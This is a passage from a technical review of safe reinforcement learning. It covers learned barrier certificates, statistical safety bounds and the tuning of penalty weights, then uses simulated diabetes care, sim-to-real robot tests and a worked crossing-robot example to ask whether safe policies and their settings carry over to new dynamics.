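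Formal verification directly searches the gaps in the recorded data. *Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Continuous Systems* (2023) solves an optimisation problem to find the worst counterexample to a proposed barrier, then verifies the final barrier mathematically. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN-controlled Systems with Neural Barrier Certificate Guidance*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025) alternate between training a controller and verifying a barrier for it until they have a controller with a proof. This kind of verification needs equations for the dynamics to determine what happens next in unrecorded states.

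If the equations are themselves a neural network fitted to data, the proof is only as reliable as the fit. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) alternates between improving a learned model, a barrier and a policy, and aims for zero violations during training. It explicitly does not aim for an end-to-end formal guarantee, and names the difficulty of measuring a neural network's uncertainty as one obstacle.

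Statistical bounds require less and need no model. If an engineer tests 10,000 randomly chosen steps and every one meets the condition, then with 95 per cent confidence, at most about 0.03 per cent of such steps violate it. But over an episode of 1,000 independent steps, a violation rate of 0.03 per cent would still mean a 26 per cent chance of at least one violation. The bound also holds only for steps like the tested ones, and a policy that continues to train may move to states where the barrier is wrong.

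*Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (2022) combines the implicit safe set algorithm with dynamics learned by a Gaussian process. It proves that a system that is safe now will be safe at the next step with probability 1 − δ. This bound also covers only one step, so the risk adds up over an episode. The proof relies on accurate uncertainty estimates from the Gaussian process.

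### How much tuning remains

Learning a certificate adds settings of its own.

| Method | Information about the dynamics | Added settings |
|---|---|---|
| Neural barrier certificate | Transitions from the policy | φ and the number of steps in the condition; in a loss like the one above, also m, w₁ and w₂ |
| Implicit safe set algorithm | Limits on speed, acceleration and turning; a simulator at every step | σ, n, k and the required decrease of the index; number of search directions, first step size and precision |
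| Learned predictive filter | Transitions for training; A and B for the certificate | Five reward weights, a threshold for "unchanged" actions, number of planned actions and constraints, solver iterations |

Some of these numbers are easier to find than a penalty weight. An engineer can calculate k and σ for the implicit safe set algorithm from a robot's top speed, braking and decision rate. A larger k than necessary keeps the robot safe but lowers its reward, so the smallest permitted value is best. The number of search directions depends on the computing time available. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, three directions gave 74 per cent of the reward that ten did, in 30 per cent of the computing time, and more than ten brought no further gain.

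The learned predictive filter brings back the older problem of choosing how large to make failure penalties. Three of its five reward weights set penalties for violating a constraint, changing the proposed action and ending the episode early by failing. As with any failure penalty, the size needed for the violation and early-ending penalties depends on the dynamics. Another weight sets a bonus for every step survived, which keeps the filter from ending episodes early to avoid future penalties.

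The best evidence that a learned barrier can reduce tuning comes from work on groups of robots. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*, call their method DGPPO. Each robot sees only its surroundings, and no one knows the dynamics. The barrier is the worst value of the constraint that the current policy will ever encounter from a given state:

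$$V(x) = \max_{k\ge 0}\,\zeta(x_k)$$

where ζ is positive when a robot breaks a constraint. As the policy runs, V can only stay the same or fall, because the worst moment still to come can't get worse when fewer moments remain. That is enough to make V a valid barrier function, and a network can learn it from recorded runs just as a critic learns future rewards. It describes what the current policy can handle, not what the system could do. If a car's policy uses only half the available braking, V marks a state as unsafe from twice the necessary stopping distance, and the safe region grows as the policy improves.

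The policy update then handles each recorded step separately. If the step met the barrier condition, the program applies the ordinary PPO update for the task. Otherwise, it only reduces the violation, with a weight ν. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, ν never has to outweigh the reward for the same step, which probably explains why its exact value matters less, though it still matters somewhat because all states share one network. Zhang and colleagues start with ν = 1 and double it halfway through training and again at three quarters.

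The DGPPO paper reports tests on seven tasks in three simulators, all with the same hyperparameters. The tests used three robots, three seeds and 32 starting conditions per trained policy. The safety rate is the share of robots that stay safe for a whole episode. Among the methods with a safety rate close to 100 per cent, DGPPO had the best task performance on every task.

The baselines needed different settings for different tasks. With a fixed penalty, every weight produced policies that were either unsafe or poor at the task, and the same weight had different effects on different tasks. Raising the weight during training, on a schedule like the one for ν, made performance progressively worse. The official code for the Lagrangian baseline used a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ for the multiplier, which leaves it almost at its starting value. Zhang and colleagues tried two starting values and then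 raised the learning rate a millionfold to 0.1, which they say was the smallest rate at which the safety constraint had an effect. Training then became erratic, with many spikes in both cost and safety. Because the constraint allowed no violations, the multiplier could only increase.

DGPPO was fairly robust to changes in its own settings, though Zhang and colleagues varied the two main ones, φ and ν, on only one task. The share of the barrier value that a step may use up, φ in the braking filter, was 0.3 by default. Other values between 0 and 1 made no significant difference, but 0 made the robots overcautious and 1.2, which breaks the theory's condition, made them unsafe. Keeping ν at 1 lowered the safety rate, and keeping it at 4 or 8 slowed learning.

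The method needs more data as a result. At each update it runs the policy twice, once with random variation to improve the policy and once without to learn the barrier, because learning V from the random runs made both safety and performance worse. On a transport task, replacing the learned barrier with a hand-made one based directly on the constraint lowered the safety rate by about 15 per cent. The safety proof requires deterministic dynamics and a barrier condition that holds in every state. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such a condition is hard to achieve by learning.

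## Do policies and settings carry over to new systems?

An engineer who has trained a safe policy may later face a heavier robot, a wetter floor or a stricter safety rule. There are three things the engineer might hope to reuse:

- the trained policy, on a system whose dynamics have changed;
- the old settings, to train a new policy on the new system;
- the trained policy, on the same system but under a new cost limit.

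### The crossing robot on another floor

On a floor where a fast crossing ends in a fall with probability 0.1, the best policy crosses fast half the time, which puts the overall probability of a fall at the limit of 0.05. If fast crossings become twice as risky, the same policy leads to a fall with probability 0.1, twice the limit. Its return is still 0.7, because a crossing earns its reward whether or not the robot falls, so an engineer who monitors only the return will not notice the extra falls. The best policy for the new floor crosses fast a quarter of the time and earns 0.55.

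Even a small change for the worse makes the policy break the constraint, because training raises the cost to the limit wherever extra cost brings extra reward, which leaves no slack. On a safer floor, the old policy stays within the limit but earns less return than it could. With a fall probability of 0.05, for example, the robot could cross fast every time and earn 1.

Retraining with an old penalty weight can produce an unsafe policy when the new floor is less dangerous, whereas reusing the old policy is unsafe when the floor is more dangerous. With λ = 7, the robot always crosses slowly when p = 0.1, because the two speeds tie at λ = 6 and a higher weight favors the slow one. When p = 0.08, they tie at λ = 7.5, so retraining with λ = 7 produces the fast policy, whose cost of 0.08 is over the limit. A failure penalty can also become too small if the new system takes longer to fail, like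 the car on ice.

With dual ascent, the old weight is a useful starting point. This example again assumes that the program finds the best policy for each weight, and it uses a step size of 1. On the floor with p = 0.08, the weight takes about 250 updates to rise from 0 to 7.5, but only 50 from 6, and the robot falls too often throughout the rise. If the new floor is more dangerous, with p = 0.2, the weight must drop from 6 to 3. The robot crosses slowly during the drop, so this adjustment causes no falls.

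If only the limit changes, say from 0.05 to 0.02, the robot should cross fast 20 per cent of the time instead of 50. One way to avoid retraining is to give the policy the limit d as an input and train it under many limits. On the original floor, it would learn to cross fast with probability 10d. But the 10 is 1/p, so it is correct only for floors with the same fall probability. If that probability doubled, the robot would fall twice as often as allowed under any limit up to 0.1.

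### Eight algorithms and unseen patients

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) measured how well trained policies handle changed dynamics in simulated diabetes care. The policy recommends insulin doses and meals, but a patient's response depends on traits the policy can't observe, such as insulin sensitivity. The study covered eight safe RL algorithms, three forms of diabetes treatment and three age groups. For each combination, the researchers trained the policy on one patient and tested it on others.

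The table gives the percentage of time that blood glucose stayed in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, and a risk index that rises with dangerous values, especially low ones. PCPO is a variant of CPO.

| Algorithm | In range, training patient | In range, unseen patients | Risk, training patient | Risk, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3 | 75.2 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
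| TRPO with a multiplier | 82.8 | 74.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

The aim was to keep glucose in range more than 80 per cent of the time, with a risk index below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients but missed both on unseen patients. The eighth, PCPO, failed on both groups. With PPO-Lagrangian, the time outside the range rose from about 3.5 hours a day for the training patients to about 6 for the unseen ones.

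Training on only one patient makes this a hard test, and training on several might have narrowed the gap. The tests also lasted seven simulated days, while training episodes lasted one, so errors that build up over time may explain part of the drop. Still, the similar drops across seven different algorithms suggest that the problem comes from enforcing the constraint only on the training dynamics, which all seven do.

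### A simulator is a system model

Those policies were never tested on a real patient. Most "model-free" policies for robots also learn in a simulator, because of the time and damage described earlier. The learning algorithm doesn't use the simulator's equations, but all its data come from them, so errors in the equations carry over to the policy. If the crossing robot's fall probability is 0.1 in the simulator but 0.2 on the real floor, training and testing in simulation will both show a cost of 0.05. More simulated tests will make that figure more precise but won't correct the error.

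As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, derived a bound on how far a simulator can understate the real cost:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\le\; C_{\text{sim}}(\pi) + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D(s,a)\big]$$

D is the distance between the simulated and real outcomes of one step, averaged over the states the policy visits in simulation. Outcomes can be random, so D uses the Wasserstein distance, which compares probability distributions. L is the fastest rate at which expected future cost can change with distance between states. When γ = 0.99, D is multiplied by 99L. If L is 1 per metre, an average error of one centimetre per step could raise the cost by as much as 0.99.

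An engineer can't evaluate this bound before trying the real system, because both D and L depend on its dynamics.

### Randomising the simulator

The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*. The program trains one policy on many versions of the simulator, each with slightly different parameters, such as mass, friction or motor strength. In the constrained form, the policy has to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big] \le d$$

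where ξ stands for the parameters of one version and the average runs over a distribution that the designer chooses.

A limit on the average cost allows the cost to be too high in some versions of the system if it is low enough in others. Suppose the crossing robot trains on floors with fall probabilities spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.15. The average is 0.1, so the best policy that doesn't adapt to the floor is the same half-and-half mixture as before. On a real floor with a fall probability of 0.15, its cost is 0.075. Widening the training range to 0–0.2 doesn't change the policy, because the average stays the same. A robot that remembered its earlier falls could do better by working out which floor it was on.

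*Robust constrained RL* requires the limit to hold in the worst version instead of on average. The table shows the best policy of this kind, again without memory, for three ranges.

| Assumed fall probability | Share of fast crossings | Return | Cost if the true probability is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08–0.12 | 42% | 0.65 | 0.0625 |
| 0.05–0.15 | 33% | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0–0.2 | 25% | 0.55 | 0.0375 |

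If the range is too narrow, the robot breaks the limit, and if it is too wide, the robot gives up return unnecessarily. Someone therefore has to choose the top of the range by hand too, and the right value depends on the dynamics. This is easier than choosing a penalty weight, because an engineer may know that a delivery robot never carries more than 5 kg, but no specification lists the right penalty weight.

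Robust methods are also harder to run. The version of the system that is worst for the reward may differ from the one that is worst for the cost. These methods also usually require large changes to an existing training program, according to As and colleagues.

The designer sets the ranges separately for each robot. The SPiDR experiments added up to 5 to the motor-gear parameter of a simulated cart-pole and up to 20 to that of a two-legged walker, and changed it by up to 60 in either direction for one axis of a humanoid's hip. Other parameters changed only in the tests, to imitate what a designer might overlook. A navigating robot became up to 5 per cent heavier and lost up to 40 per cent of the damping in its joints, while a four-legged one ran with less friction and a lighter or heavier torso.

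Under such changes, policies trained on a single simulator and policies trained with domain randomisation both exceeded the cost limit on all six simulated tasks. For a simulated race car, As and colleagues also widened the range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policies still exceeded the limit. Every range they tried was centred on 0.5. The result fits the arithmetic for the crossing robot, although a real car's cost needn't depend on the throttle so simply.

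### Penalising disagreement between simulators

SPiDR, the method that gives the paper its title, keeps domain randomisation but changes the cost:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + w\,\upsilon(s,a)$$

At each step, the program computes the next state from the current state and action in several versions of the simulator, then adds up the variances of the predictions to get υ. (The paper uses λ for w, although it isn't a Lagrange multiplier.) The penalty grows as the versions disagree, so the policy learns to avoid situations where the outcome depends on parameters the designer is unsure of. For a simulated cart-pole, the disagreement was greatest when the pole was near upright and the push was strong, where a small error can decide which way the pole falls.

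A simpler approach is to train with a stricter limit than the real one. On the real race car, lowering the training limit reduced the cost but didn't bring it within the real limit, even at a training limit of zero, which no learned policy met in simulation. A stricter limit also requires the same extra caution in every state, including those the simulator predicts well.

The main tests used two real machines, a small remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. The car's safety cost rose with the energy of a collision, and leaving the test area added to it. The Go1 had a cost of 1 for every time step with a joint near the end of its range. As and colleagues trained all policies only in simulation, with five seeds, and ran each policy five times on the car or ten times on the Go1. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but far exceeded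 it on both machines. With SPiDR, the average cost stayed within the limit on both.

SPiDR's extra caution did little harm to performance. The car even performed better with SPiDR, because the faster policies trained without it tended to overshoot the target. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of performance when moved from simulation to hardware. With a robust method called RAMU, the Go1 followed commands in only 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest. However, RAMU was trained on a single simulator with its default settings, and As and colleagues think that domain randomisation might have helped.

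These results are better evidence than another simulated benchmark, because nobody wrote the equations that govern the real machines. But choosing w took some knowledge of those machines. The recommended procedure starts in simulation, with values of w that make the added penalty about as large as the cost. The engineer then tries the largest value on the real system and lowers it until the measured cost is close to the limit. The values tested on the car were 45, 55, 60 and 65, and with 45 the car met the limit and still reached the goal. On a simulated cart-pole, 0.6 was enough for every range of motor strength tested.

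Part of the difference between 0.6 and 45 may come from units. The same variance is 10,000 times smaller in square metres than in square centimetres, so w depends on the units the designer uses for the state, and an engineer can't simply copy its value to another robot.

SPiDR's safety proof assumes that the added penalty is at least as large as the effect of the simulator's error. But disagreement between simulators, like disagreement between learned networks, doesn't reveal errors that they all share, such as a missing brake delay. In one simulated test, the race car trained without tyre forces or detailed motor dynamics, and the test simulator included both. SPiDR was the only method to meet the limit, so its penalty was probably large enough to cover these effects even though it couldn't measure them.

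### Policies that adapt after training

Another approach, *in-context* RL, lets the policy adjust to the new task while it runs. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, chooses each action based on the history of states, actions, rewards and costs. Its weights stay fixed, but its behaviour can change as the history grows.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, added a Lagrange multiplier to such a policy. The network also predicts the immediate cost ĉ of each action, and the program makes costly actions less likely:

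$$\pi_\lambda(a) \propto \pi(a)\,e^{-\lambda \hat c(a)}, \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\lambda_k + \eta\,\frac{G_k - d}{d_{\max}},\; 0,\; \lambda_{\max}\Big)$$

G_k is the cost of episode k, d is the limit, and d_max is the highest limit used in training. This is dual ascent again, but it runs on the new task instead of during training. Each new task starts with λ = 0, so the first episode has no correction.

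The engineer doesn't have to choose λ for each task but does need an upper bound for each environment. The bounds were 1 for the grid world DarkRoom, 10 for a navigating car and the running robot HalfCheetah, and 30 for the navigating robot Point and for Ant. They differ by up to a factor of 30 even though the method rescales the costs in each environment. To set them, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues tested eight weights from 0.3 to 1,000 on training tasks and kept the largest one up to which the return stayed above 75 per cent of its value at λ = 0. They chose the step size once, in DarkRoom, as a multiple of the bound. This rule is more systematic than guessing, but someone has to choose the 75 per cent threshold, and the tests require training tasks that resemble the new ones.

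The adaptive multiplier reduced the share of episodes over the limit in all five environments, compared with keeping λ at zero. On Ant, though, the share fell only from 21 to 18 per cent, and the episodes that broke the limit did so by more on average. The average excess across all episodes, counting those within the limit as zero, rose from 1.6 to 2.2.

The same experiments tested single policies under many cost limits. Each trial drew its limit at random from the range used in training, such as 10 to 50 for the navigation tasks. Training on examples with varied limits, instead of only the highest one, improved both return and cost for both versions of the policy in only two of the five environments. In DarkRoom, varying the limits cut the share of episodes over the limit by almost 10 percentage points. The results don't show whether such a policy can follow a limit much stricter than those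 used in training.

The new tasks had hidden goals and obstacles in new places, or new speed limits, but the robots' physics stayed the same. The policies also learned from a teacher program with its own hand-set numbers for each environment. In the navigation tasks, for example, its route planner added a penalty of 1,000 for each grid cell near a known hazard when less than half the permitted cost remained, and 0.3 otherwise.

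Earlier work tried to carry caution from one task to the next by *meta-learning*. This method trains a program on a series of tasks so that it needs little data for a new one. *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) gave each task a *safeguard*, a small state machine that tracks events and penalizes the program for breaking a rule. In a grid world based on Minecraft, the first safeguards forbid any contact with lava. A later one allows contact after the program has collected wood and visited a workbench, for instance to build a bridge.

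One method reportedly comes close to the minimum number of violations in a grid world, a shooting game and the fine-tuning of a language model. It needs no system model, but people have to write the safeguards, and the program has to recognise things such as lava. A rule like "never touch lava" applies to any robot, but it doesn't specify how early a heavier robot must brake, which depends on the robot's dynamics.

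### What a model-based controller has to redo

With a model-based controller, an engineer can often measure the new value and substitute it for the old one, as with the weaker brakes on the wet road. Settings derived from the old value also need updating. On that road, an MPC controller that relies on its horizon for safety has to plan 34 steps ahead instead of 20, at ten steps per second. To change a limit on speed or distance, the engineer changes one number in the constraint.

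The advantage depends on whether the engineer can measure the parameter safely. If the crossing robot's model consists only of a fall probability of 0.2, estimating it to within about 10 per cent takes roughly 400 fast crossings, including about 80 falls. A physical model that predicts falls from friction is much more useful, because the robot can measure friction by dragging a foot across the floor.

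Some parameters, such as a patient's insulin sensitivity, can't be measured directly. In the diabetes study, Kwon and colleagues estimated the combined effect of these parameters. A neural network learned a set of typical glucose responses. For each patient, the program then used least squares to find the mixture of responses that best matched that patient's recent records. This takes one short calculation and doesn't require retraining the policy. The average prediction error was 2.8 mg/dL over two hours.

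A safety filter, called a shield, used these predictions to discourage actions that would take glucose below 80 mg/dL. The clinical limit is 70, so this left a margin of 10 for prediction errors. For patients with type 2 diabetes and an insulin pump, the filter raised PPO-Lagrangian's time in range by 14 percentage points, to 93 per cent. For those without a pump, the gain was only 4 points, and glucose levels became more variable.

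The accompanying proof shows that if the prediction error stays within the margin with a given probability, any action the filter permits is safe over the prediction period with at least that probability. But the filter makes unsafe actions less likely without ruling them out. It also stops checking predictions when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small errors there caused repeated overcorrections, so the proof doesn't cover a whole episode. Kwon and colleagues also warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could make the predictions wrong. The model then doesn't include the cause of the change, and refitting the old responses may not help.

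A controller can also start with a rough model and learn to do without it. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, mixed the action of an MPC controller with that of a model-free policy:

$$a = \beta(s)\,a_{\text{MPC}} + (1-\beta(s))\,a_{\text{RL}}$$

The weight β starts close to 1, so the MPC controller has the most influence at first. β can fall in states that the program has experienced often, as the learned policy improves. In reported simulations of safety-critical systems, training was safe even when the model's parameters were more than 60 per cent off. That tolerance can't be general, because the braking filter overestimated the brakes by 67 per cent and the car crashed at most of the filter's settings. How much model error a controller can tolerate depends on the direction of the error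 and on the safety margin.

The program adjusts β to maximise the predicted return, so safety influences β only to the extent that failures lower the reward. In theory, β reaches zero once the model-free policy is optimal, and the MPC controller then no longer affects the action. If the system changes again, the model-free policy acts alone under the new dynamics until β adjusts.
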